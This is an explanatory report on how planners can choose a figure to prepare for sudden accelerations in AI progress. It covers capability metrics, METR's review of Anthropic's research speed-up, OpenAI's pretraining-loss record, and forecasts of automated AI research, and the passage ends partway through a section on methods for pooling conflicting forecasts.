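# Choosing a planning figure for sudden jumps in AI capability when estimates conflict

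## What is a planning figure, and how is a jump in AI capability measured?

A planning figure is the value of an uncertain future quantity that a plan has to cope with. Planners need one when they must commit money and people before the quantity is known. For those preparing for advances in artificial intelligence, the quantity is often the pace of progress. For example, a government agency that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities might have to decide whether its two-year budget should prepare for progress at twice the earlier rate or at ten times that rate. At twice the rate, the two years would bring four years' worth of earlier progress, which the agency could perhaps handle with more testers and quicker procedures. At ten times the rate, they would bring twenty years' worth, and tests would be out of date before they were first used. The agency would then probably need automated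 testing, computing power on standby and legal authority to act within days. Preparing for the faster rate costs far more, and much of the money would be wasted if the pace only doubled.

### Forecasts, planning figures and triggers

A forecast is a statement about what will probably happen, and events can prove it wrong. A planning figure is a choice about what to prepare for. The agency can believe that the pace of progress will most likely double and still prepare for a tenfold increase, just as a household insures against a fire it doesn't expect. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare this with defence planning, where military planners disagree about how likely a crisis over Taiwan is but work out a response without waiting for agreement. They warn against basing plans on futures that are comfortable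 and seem probable. They also note that two officials who accept identical forecasts may reasonably decide differently, because their aims, options and tolerance for risk differ.

A trigger is an observable event or measurement, agreed in advance, that sets off a review or an action. Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers: AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. The agency could budget for the doubled pace and switch to the larger plan when a trigger occurs. This works only if enough time remains to make the switch. At ten times the earlier rate, AI would advance as much during a six-month hiring round as it previously did in five years.

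### Several answers from one set of beliefs

Three values could serve as the planning figure. The most likely value is the one with the highest probability, which statisticians call the mode. The highest credible value is the largest one that informed people can defend with a stated mechanism or evidence. Without that condition, anyone could raise it by naming a bigger number. It is related to the UK government's "reasonable worst case", a severe but plausible version of a risk that officials use for planning. The evidenced value is the one that existing measurements best support, before anyone projects it forward or discounts it. For Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, it is about twice the earlier pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a news report on a review of the company's internal data by METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities.

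The most likely value is easy to confuse with other "central" numbers. Suppose the agency's advisers settle on these probabilities, invented here for the arithmetic, for the pace of AI progress over the next two years relative to the earlier rate:

| Pace relative to earlier rate | 1x | 2x | 3x | 5x | 10x | 20x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 30% | 25% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of this pace or less | 15% | 45% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

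The mode, the most likely value, is 2x. The median, the value at which the running total of probability first passes one half, is 3x. The mean, which weights every value by its probability, is 5x. The 90% quantile, which the true pace has a one in ten chance of exceeding, is 10x. So the agency's two options, 2x and 10x, can both come from a single table that everyone accepts.

A new argument can also change some of these numbers without changing the others. If somebody persuades the advisers that the last tenth of the probability belongs at 40x, the mean rises from 5x to 7x while the mode, the median and the 90% quantile stay the same. A long upper tail like this is natural for the pace of AI, which has no obvious ceiling.

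The right quantile to budget for depends on the cost ratio, which is the cost of preparing for one unit too little divided by the cost of preparing for one unit too much. The choice of quantile matters less for low-regret measures, which are cheap or are useful even if the feared jump never comes. An example is an up-to-date list of whom to call at each AI company.

### Four measures of progress

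The speed-up multiplier is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. At 2x, one year brings as much progress as two years did in the earlier period. The result depends on which period is chosen. If a score rose by 5 points a year, then by 10, then by 20, the multiplier is 2x against the middle period and 4x against the first. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but cautioned that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the multiplier. The result also depends on which models are included. Infobae reported that an earlier Anthropic document gave 1.7x, and that METR reached 1.9x by including models Anthropic had not yet released.

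Researchers' productivity is different from the speed-up multiplier, though people often confuse the two. Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The models improved at roughly twice the old rate that year. METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little effort and a faster individual does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. Anthropic's contributors also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

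A multiplier compares rates of change in some score, often a capability index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. No single benchmark works for long because, as *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) explains, benchmarks saturate (the best models all score near the top) and drop out of use. The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes as a combination of 37 benchmarks. It uses item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related mathematics index. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply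 the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half.

The resulting scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes, so it makes no sense to call GPT-5 15% better. The ratio of two growth rates is the same whatever zero and unit are chosen, which is how METR could derive a multiplier from Anthropic's own version of the index. But stretching one end of the scale would change that ratio, and nothing outside the statistical model guarantees that a point near the top represents the same gain as a point lower down. The index does track something real, since *Frontier Lag* found a correlation of 0.93 across 53 models with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' preferences. Its main omission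 is work that can't be marked automatically, so METR thinks its multiplier may overstate the true improvement.

The time horizon is easier to picture. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR timed professionals on software tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out the standard form, in which p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

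log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is the time at which log₂(t) = α/β. Requiring 80% success shortens the horizon, drastically so when β is small, meaning that success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%, so a horizon quoted without its success rate is close to meaningless.

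In a list of common misreadings published by METR, one of the measure's creators explains that the horizon is the amount of human labour an AI can replace, not the time it can work unattended, and that the AI usually does the work much faster. He also gives the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5, from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and notes that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. The tasks are tidy and self-contained, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that horizons on real, messy work are far shorter. The measure also becomes less reliable as models improve, because METR needs tasks that the models fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In a review of capability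 metrics, METR (2026) notes that some measures based on human effort stop working altogether once AI beats people at every level of spending.

Log-perplexity is the measure furthest from everyday tasks. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Developers compute it by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next, then averaging over the text. OpenAI published values for its models on its internal code: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the drop from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 40% to about 47%, and no one could have predicted new theorems from that change alone.

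OpenAI lists the drawbacks of log-perplexity. Companies test on different text, the number doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and text has an unknown minimum level of unpredictability, near which tiny gains may represent large advances. The measure also misses the effect of reasoning, the step-by-step working that models write out before they answer, which raised capability enormously without lowering log-perplexity. Companies' results can be compared when they use the same test text and the same method of splitting it into tokens, as Microsoft did when it reported 0.819 for one of its models.

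The record of OpenAI's models suggests that planners cannot pick one measure and convert the others into it. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period, by Lee's figures, the time horizon rose about ninetyfold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Log-perplexity began to fall again with GPT-5.3, so any conversion rate based on the earlier years would have failed immediately.

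Equal steps on a single measure can also represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, so a tenfold rise in horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller advance than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Converting a horizon into a research speed-up also requires data on how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. The agency should therefore state its planning figure in the measure closest to its own work and give the baseline period or success rate.

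### One-off jumps and lasting acceleration

A capability jump is a gain in AI capability much larger than the earlier trend would give in the same time. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by the number of years of progress at the previous rate that would have produced the same improvement. Its example is computer chess, where the ratings of the best programs rose above their trend in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress. The method requires a judgment about which trend to extend, and it excludes measures that start from zero, where any first step is infinitely large. Jumps worth more than about ten years seem to be rare across all technologies, and AI Impacts had verified around five such jumps.

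After a one-off jump, progress resumes at the old pace from a higher level, whereas a lasting acceleration changes the pace itself. A jump worth five years keeps AI five years ahead of the old trend. If progress instead runs at m times the old pace, AI is (m − 1) × t years ahead after t years, so a 2x pace takes five years to build the same lead and a 10x pace takes less than seven months. The agency could handle the jump with borrowed staff and a hard year of catching up, but it would need permanent capacity for the acceleration. The rarity of ten-year steps is also less reassuring than it looks, because a steady 10x pace covers ten years' worth of progress in twelve months without any single step large enough to be listed.

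A one-off jump and a faster trend can arrive together. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought a one-off improvement and also a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models, although a fourth measure, which allows models five attempts at a coding problem and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Early on, a jump and a faster trend are hard to tell apart. The title of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which can be read as a rate of more than 4x or as a jump of a little over six extra months. According to the same analysis, the pace may fall back if the model owed its lead to an unusual amount of computing power. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that one could defend the view that Mythos was a single step on an unchanged trend if one looked only at public models, but that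 the unreleased models METR saw rule it out.

Automated AI research, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce better AI systems, could cause either a one-time jump or a sustained acceleration. Better models find more ideas, which are then used to build still better models. The outcome depends on how strong this loop is at each turn. If the models find a stock of simple insights that people had missed, and the remaining ideas are much harder to find, capability jumps and then progress returns to roughly its old pace. OpenAI considers a sudden burst of such insights conceivable as soon as 2027. If each gain in capability speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down, the acceleration sustains itself. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) notes that in some economic models, many years of progress then happen within months.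 AI Impacts points out that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last, though it might look like one from outside. The group was sceptical because feedback loops are common and very rarely run far enough to dominate. In a note on the economics of the question, METR (2026) lists what could make this loop stop, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and finds the evidence for none of them overwhelming.

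## How fast is AI improving, and why do the estimates disagree?

The best measurement so far of how quickly AI progress is speeding up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's unpublished records and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In November 2026, OpenAI released its own figures, from which METR calculated a sevenfold acceleration on a different measure. Forecasts for the next few years differ even more. Some people expect AI to do nearly all AI research by the end of 2027, while others expect shortages of computing power to hold progress back for much longer.

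### METR's study of Anthropic

Anthropic showed METR the scores of unreleased models, sample test tasks, and how much money its AI agents spent on them. METR also saw records of training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, internal surveys, and data on which staff produced which advances. It interviewed about 15 key people, according to extracts published by thezvi. The interviews left out especially sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few items.

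The main calculation compares how fast Anthropic's models rose on the company's capability index before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, redraws the chart with a later trend of about 29 points a year. That implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. The earlier rate is consistent with public scores, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in mid-2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140 about eight months later.

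METR's overall judgement is less precise than the interval. It thinks the true pace is probably around 2x but would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x. Over a two-year budget, those lower and upper figures would mean 2.6 and 6 years of progress at the earlier pace. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported some disagreement within METR's team, although most who worked on the project settled on a doubling. They had reasons to doubt a doubling beforehand, because new ideas get harder to find and AI progress has depended heavily on growth in computing power. A doubling would therefore need a remarkable increase in something else.

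METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Infobae reported that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but calls that share very uncertain. If the share applies to the extra 0.9x, AI accounts for about 0.7x, and Anthropic would be running at about 1.2x without AI. Anthropic's researchers mostly use AI as an assistant, and METR saw only early signs of AI making important contributions on its own. METR also thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

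The evidence for the 80% is much harder to check than the evidence for the 1.9x, which anyone can test by fitting new lines to the published index scores. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of what METR had found most informative. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement about the role of AI more than METR itself considers ideal. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the exact causes would give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

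METR also acknowledges that its estimate of the pace could be too low. Some growth rates had risen again shortly before the study ended, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR adds that Anthropic's July models may plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

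### OpenAI's log-perplexity record

OpenAI's log-perplexity figures cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of its internal code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these figures, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. In their fit, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

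The difference between the two rates could matter a lot for planning. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities to appear when log-perplexity reaches 0.68 to 0.70, though it does not know which ones. Its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76. Getting from there to the expected range would take about five to six months at the 2026 rate, or about three years at the earlier rate.

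The sevenfold figure depends heavily on the baseline, because the earlier rate was so close to zero. Between GPT-4 (about 0.91) and GPT-4o (0.904), the score fell by roughly 0.005 a year. The 2026 rate is about thirty times that, though the rounding in GPT-4's score alone could change this multiple greatly. Over the whole record, the score fell from 0.99 to 0.76 in about four years, an average of a little under 0.06 a year. The 2026 rate is less than three times that average.

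The commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the long average is closer to the truth. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) and then released the accumulated improvements together. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026, close to the bend in the curve, as two years of research arriving at once. If gw is right, the fall is mostly a one-off jump and should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

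In a footnote, OpenAI similarly attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only in smaller part to automation, though it says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. METR concluded nearly the opposite about Anthropic, that computing power was not the cause and AI assistance was the main one. Both accounts could be true, since the companies had different histories. A planner should therefore be wary of using the causes found at one company to predict the pace at another.

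A standard scaling law shows how large a change the curve represents. In simplified form it is

L = E + k·C^(−b)

where L is log-perplexity, E is the unavoidable unpredictability of the text, C is effective computing power (the hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms), and k and b are constants. If C grows by the same percentage every year, the gap between L and E shrinks by a fixed percentage, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. A faster fall therefore requires C to grow faster. If E were 0.5, for example, and the gap had narrowed from 0.4 to 0.3, a sevenfold faster fall would require C's growth rate, measured in doublings per year, to have risen more than ninefold. That is hard to believe as a permanent change, but easier to believe if several years of improvements came out together.

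Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI, has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible because OpenAI's test sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts more text into each token, each token is harder to predict, and an equally good model gets a worse score. With 5% more text per token, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would have been about 0.96, so GPT-4o's 0.904 would be a larger improvement than the curve shows. The estimate of the earlier rate would then be too low and the multiplier too high. The fall during 2026 would remain, provided that the recent models share a tokenizer. Measuring the loss per byte of text would remove the tokenizer problem.

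Loss has fallen at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows Anthropic's loss curve from the first Claude model of 2023 to three unreleased models. The unreleased model from November 2026 has a much lower loss and a much higher index score than Anthropic's best public model.

### Why a sevenfold and a twofold acceleration are compatible

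The 7.1x figure is for OpenAI's pretraining and the 1.9x figure is for Anthropic's finished models, so they could differ even if both were exact. Figures for pretraining and for finished models would probably differ within a single company too. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and successful actions. This can greatly improve the model's abilities without changing its pretraining loss.

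Models with almost the same loss can differ in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan found the same pattern at Anthropic, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 even scored lower than o3 (137 versus 149) despite having a lower loss (0.876 versus 0.902).

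So pretraining stood almost still for years while the index kept rising, which means that a recovery in pretraining produces a huge multiplier on loss and a modest one on the index. Suppose that pretraining provided a share s of the earlier yearly gain on the index. If pretraining speeds up 7.1 times and everything else continues as before, the index speeds up by

(1 − s) + 7.1s = 1 + 6.1s

If s is 15%, the result is 1.9x. That share is invented, and the formula assumes that equal falls in loss add equal numbers of points, which GPT-4.5 shows is only roughly true. But the calculation shows how small pretraining's contribution must have been for both figures to hold.

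By the same arithmetic, 1.9x may not be a ceiling. In this example, pretraining now supplies more than half of the yearly gain. Its pace might double again in the burst of AI-made discoveries that OpenAI considers conceivable for 2027, and the index would then rise at about three times its original rate.

### What outsiders can see

Epoch AI tested for acceleration by checking whether a single straight trend fit public results better than separate trends or a trend that bends. The single trend fit best for only one of its four measures, an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark that allows five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. The other three measures showed acceleration, but Epoch AI warns against attributing it entirely to reasoning, because developers began using more computing power per answer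 and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

These tests concern a change that began in 2024, whereas METR's comparison starts in October 2025. In a comment added after METR's study to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) argues against multiplying the two speedups to conclude that AI now advances at four times its original pace. nostalgebraist attributes the 2024 acceleration to OpenAI and finds no sign of it in Anthropic's models at the time. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, by a similar factor of about two. On this account, each company sped up once, and Anthropic's acceleration could be the delayed effect of the same training methods.

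That is a strong challenge to the claim that AI assistance caused most of the speed-up. To answer it, METR would have to rely on its finding that AI's contribution grew during 2026, and the evidence for that is largely redacted. The argument also matters to anyone who deals with every company's models, such as the agency that tests for dangerous abilities, because its workload depends on the best model on the market, whoever made it. If OpenAI was already advancing at the faster pace in 2025 and Anthropic has now overtaken it, progress at the leading edge has sped up by much less than 1.9x over the past year.

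People also disagree about how much the evidence for acceleration depends on the unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, believes the acceleration is visible only when they are included, while nostalgebraist sees Anthropic's change of trend in public scores alone. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because few public models have appeared since Mythos, which makes a one-time jump hard to distinguish from a faster rate of improvement. dprkay notes that two of the unreleased models are only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead of public ones from the same dates, or about three weeks of progress at the new pace. Much of what the unreleased models add to the evidence therefore comes from the last model in METR's chart.

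dprkay estimates that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the chart well. For a two-year plan, this hardly differs from METR's version: after the jump, it gives 3.3 years' worth of progress at the earlier rate instead of 3.8. A jump followed by the old slope would give only two, but the unreleased models make that reading difficult to defend. Relying on public models carries a further risk as they improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

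### From faster staff to faster research

Much higher multipliers than 2x come from asking researchers about their own work. The twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported was double what they had claimed a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. A simple formula from computing, Amdahl's law, shows how this could coexist with a company that moves only twice as fast. If AI speeds up a fraction f of the work by a factor k and leaves the rest alone, the whole speeds up by

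1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster (k = 12, f = 0.5), the work as a whole goes 1.85 times faster. The other half might be waiting for experiments to finish, or decisions that people still make slowly. If AI could speed up nine tenths of the work by the same factor, the overall gain would be 5.7x. The overall gain therefore depends as much on the fraction of the work that AI can reach as on how good AI is at that work.

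OpenAI's *Research acceleration* points to a smaller gain. The company asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If a team's output were proportional to its headcount, a team that lost 40% of its people would need agents that raised output by about 1.7x to break even. The same reasoning for computing power gives about 1.4x. These values are rough, because researchers may have other reasons to keep colleagues and computers, but they are far below 12x.

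The agents' abilities are also uneven. OpenAI estimates that they succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models for users. Success on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

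Naam, by contrast, uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the company's task horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts predict. Both findings can be right, because an agent may go from failing at most long tasks to completing nearly half of them without becoming reliable at any. That progress helps research managers who can check the results and discard failures, but full automation requires reliability.

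Estimates of individual speed-ups also depend on how they are defined. *My picture of the present in AI* gives an engineering speed-up of 1.4x at the start of 2026, rising to about 1.6x at OpenAI and Anthropic before Mythos appeared. Kwa derived a gain of more than 2x per researcher from the eightfold increase in Anthropic's merged code, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with this conclusion.

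### Projections and the bottleneck objection

Whether the pace rises far above 2x depends on what happens when AI does most of the research. Economists describe the feedback with a quantity usually written r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. If I is all the research effort so far and A is the efficiency of AI software, then A grows in proportion to I^r. Once AI supplies the effort, new effort arrives at a rate proportional to A. Total effort then grows at a proportional rate of

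A / I = I^(r − 1)

As effort accumulates, this growth rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. At r = 2, each doubling of total effort takes half as long as the one before. At r = 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long, and the explosion dies out.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025), of the research organisation Forethought, extended this model to include the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research and the distance to the physical limits of efficient software. They guessed that such an explosion had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into less than one. These figures assume that AI can already do all of the research, so they can't be used directly as a forecast for 2027 or 2028. They are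 more useful for choosing a highest credible value, because they are based on a stated mechanism.

Other forecasters project dates. thezvi reports that Benjamin Todd, extrapolating Anthropic's internal data, expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and considers near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation leads to complete self-improvement, without people, in less than a year. Both projections assume that the recent trend continues through the hardest parts of the job. An eight-parameter model by Kwa, listed in METR's *Notes*, projected 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. It dates from February 2026, before the acceleration was clear.

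The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, has become a common yardstick. In it, AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by about the end of 2026 and triples it in January 2027. thezvi considers Anthropic several months ahead of this schedule. Comparing the two requires a conversion, because METR measured all progress on the index, while the scenario's multiplier applies only to algorithms. If algorithms provide half of all progress, an overall pace of 1.9x requires algorithmic progress of 2.8x, which would put Anthropic a few months ahead. If AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, it speeds up algorithmic progress by about 2.4x, and the lead is smaller. Naam notes that the project's leaders still forecast a fairly early take-off in their recent updates, but objects that they rely on benchmarks far tidier than real research.

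Ege Erdil, a researcher formerly at Epoch AI, makes the best-known economic case for bottlenecks in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Improving AI software has required both more computing power for experiments and more research effort. Because the two increased together, the past record cannot show how much progress extra research effort would produce without more computing power. If researchers cannot replace experiments with thought, a million extra AI researchers would mostly be waiting for the same computers.

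Amdahl's law makes the objection precise. If AI can speed up only half of the work, even infinitely fast AI can at most double the pace, and Anthropic, at about 1.9x, would already be close to that limit. If AI can speed up nine tenths of the work, the limit is 10x. The 1.9x figure is consistent with both cases, so we can't tell from it whether progress has almost finished accelerating or has barely begun to. Sceptics have to explain why the fraction would stay low as AI learns to choose better experiments and make each one cheaper, while those who expect an explosion have to show that AI can speed up nearly all of the work.

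METR looked for limits in algorithms, computing power, experiments and data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, and saw no evidence of significant ones. This weakens the objection for 2027 only somewhat, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it is not confident in its conclusion. It also looked only one year ahead, while Erdil's argument concerns the whole path to full automation.

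### Which disagreements more evidence can settle

The estimates conflict partly because the 7.1x on log-perplexity, the 12x in staff polls and the 1.9x on the index measure different quantities. Their average would be meaningless, and more data won't make them agree. A planner can resolve this part of the conflict immediately by choosing the quantity that drives the workload, which for a testing agency is probably the ability of finished models.

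Comparing the estimates also requires care because their definitions differ. Todd's date is for Claude leading research, while Kwa's is for 99% automation, and a company could reach the first milestone years before the second. The meaning of "twice as fast" also depends on whether the comparison uses Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 or the whole industry in 2025.

METR and its critics disagree partly because METR's staff saw evidence about the causes of Anthropic's acceleration that nostalgebraist and dprkay could not. A government may be able to obtain this evidence, and thezvi urges the US Congress to demand the full report. Other planners will have to wait for Anthropic's own analysis, which McCandlish promised in November. Better access would not end the argument, though, because researchers at METR and Anthropic who had seen the evidence were still unsure how to interpret it.

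The hardest disagreement is about causes, because people who agree on the curve so far can still expect it to continue differently. If OpenAI's fall in loss came from a backlog, the fall should slow during 2027. If Anthropic's acceleration was a delayed effect of reinforcement learning, its slope should stay near the present level, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI assistance is the main cause and the bottlenecks are weak, both companies should accelerate again as their models improve. Until one of these patterns appears, the measurements support a pace of about 2x, and a much higher estimate depends on a theory about why the pace changed.

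| Kind of figure | Value | What it describes | Source | Main assumption or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 1.9x (1.5x to 2.8x) | Growth of Anthropic's index since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate | METR | Equal steps on the index represent equal progress |
| Measured | 7.1x | Fall in OpenAI's log-perplexity since February 2026, relative to the earlier rate | Cotra and Denain | The earlier rate was close to zero |
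| Measured | 3 of 4 measures accelerated | Change of trend when reasoning models arrived | Epoch AI | Several training methods changed together |
| Estimated from internal data | 23% to 46% | Agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours, March to October 2026 | OpenAI | Covers one company's tasks |
| Judgement | About 2x (1.3x or 3x possible) | Anthropic's overall pace on well-specified tasks | METR | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |
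| Judgement | About 80% | Share of Anthropic's acceleration due to AI | Infobae, reporting METR | Other causes are hard to separate |
| Projection | As soon as 2027 | Possible burst of AI-made advances in pretraining | OpenAI | Pretraining research resembles mathematics |
| Projection | End of 2027 | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Todd, quoted by thezvi | Recent trends continue |
| Projection | About 2032 | 99% automation of AI research | Kwa, in METR's *Notes* | A simple model from February 2026 |
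| Projection | About 60%; about 20% | Chance of more than 3, or more than 10, years' progress in under a year | Davidson and Houlden | AI can already do all AI research |

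## How should conflicting estimates be combined?

Forecasters who agree on what "ten times the earlier pace" means can still disagree widely about how likely it is. A planner who consults several of them has to combine their estimates, or at least decide how much weight to give each one. Most methods of combining them produce similar results for the middle of the range but different results for the upper end, which matters most to anyone preparing for a capability jump.

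In an invented example, three groups of forecasters estimate the average pace of AI progress over the next two years, relative to the earlier rate. To keep the arithmetic short, they consider only four values. The lower rows show their answers combined by the methods explained below.

| | 1.5x | 2x | 3x | 10x | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 30% | 9% | 1% | 1.9x |
| Group B | 20% | 50% | 25% | 5% | 2.6x |
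| Group C | 5% | 20% | 40% | 35% | 5.2x |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 28.3% | 33.3% | 24.7% | 13.7% | 3.2x |
| Linear pool, weights of 40, 40 and 20% | 33.0% | 36.0% | 21.6% | 9.4% | 2.8x |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 24.0% | 41.1% | 27.5% | 7.4% | 2.7x |

### Averaging single numbers

The quickest method is to ask each group for one number and average the answers. The groups' medians are 1.5x, 2x and 3x, which average about 2.2x. An agency that saw only this figure would not learn that the groups' average probability of 10x is almost 14%. Group C could raise its probability of 10x from 35% to 49% without changing its median, so the agency would still see 2.2x.

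Real forecasts lose as much when people reduce them to one number. Toby Ord's example in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median is 2030, and he sees a one in ten chance that it will take more than 25 years. Ord points out that almost everyone who heard this forecast summarized as "four years" would take it to mean three to five.

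Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, has collected expert forecasts whose true answers later became known. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, reports that the average of the experts' medians missed by a mean of 1,472 times the true value across 49 panels. When he combined the experts' probability distributions with equal weights and took the median of the combined distribution, the mean miss was 3.8 times the true value. A few enormous errors dominate the first figure, so the exact ratio between the two figures is not very meaningful, but averaging point estimates did not protect against those errors. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that larger panels made averages of point forecasts less accurate and pooled distributions more accurate. He concludes that analysts should not combine experts' point estimates at all.

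### Averaging probabilities

A linear pool averages the probabilities themselves, one outcome at a time. If group i has weight wᵢ and gives outcome x the probability pᵢ(x), and the weights add up to one, the pooled probability is

p(x) = w₁p₁(x) + w₂p₂(x) + w₃p₃(x)

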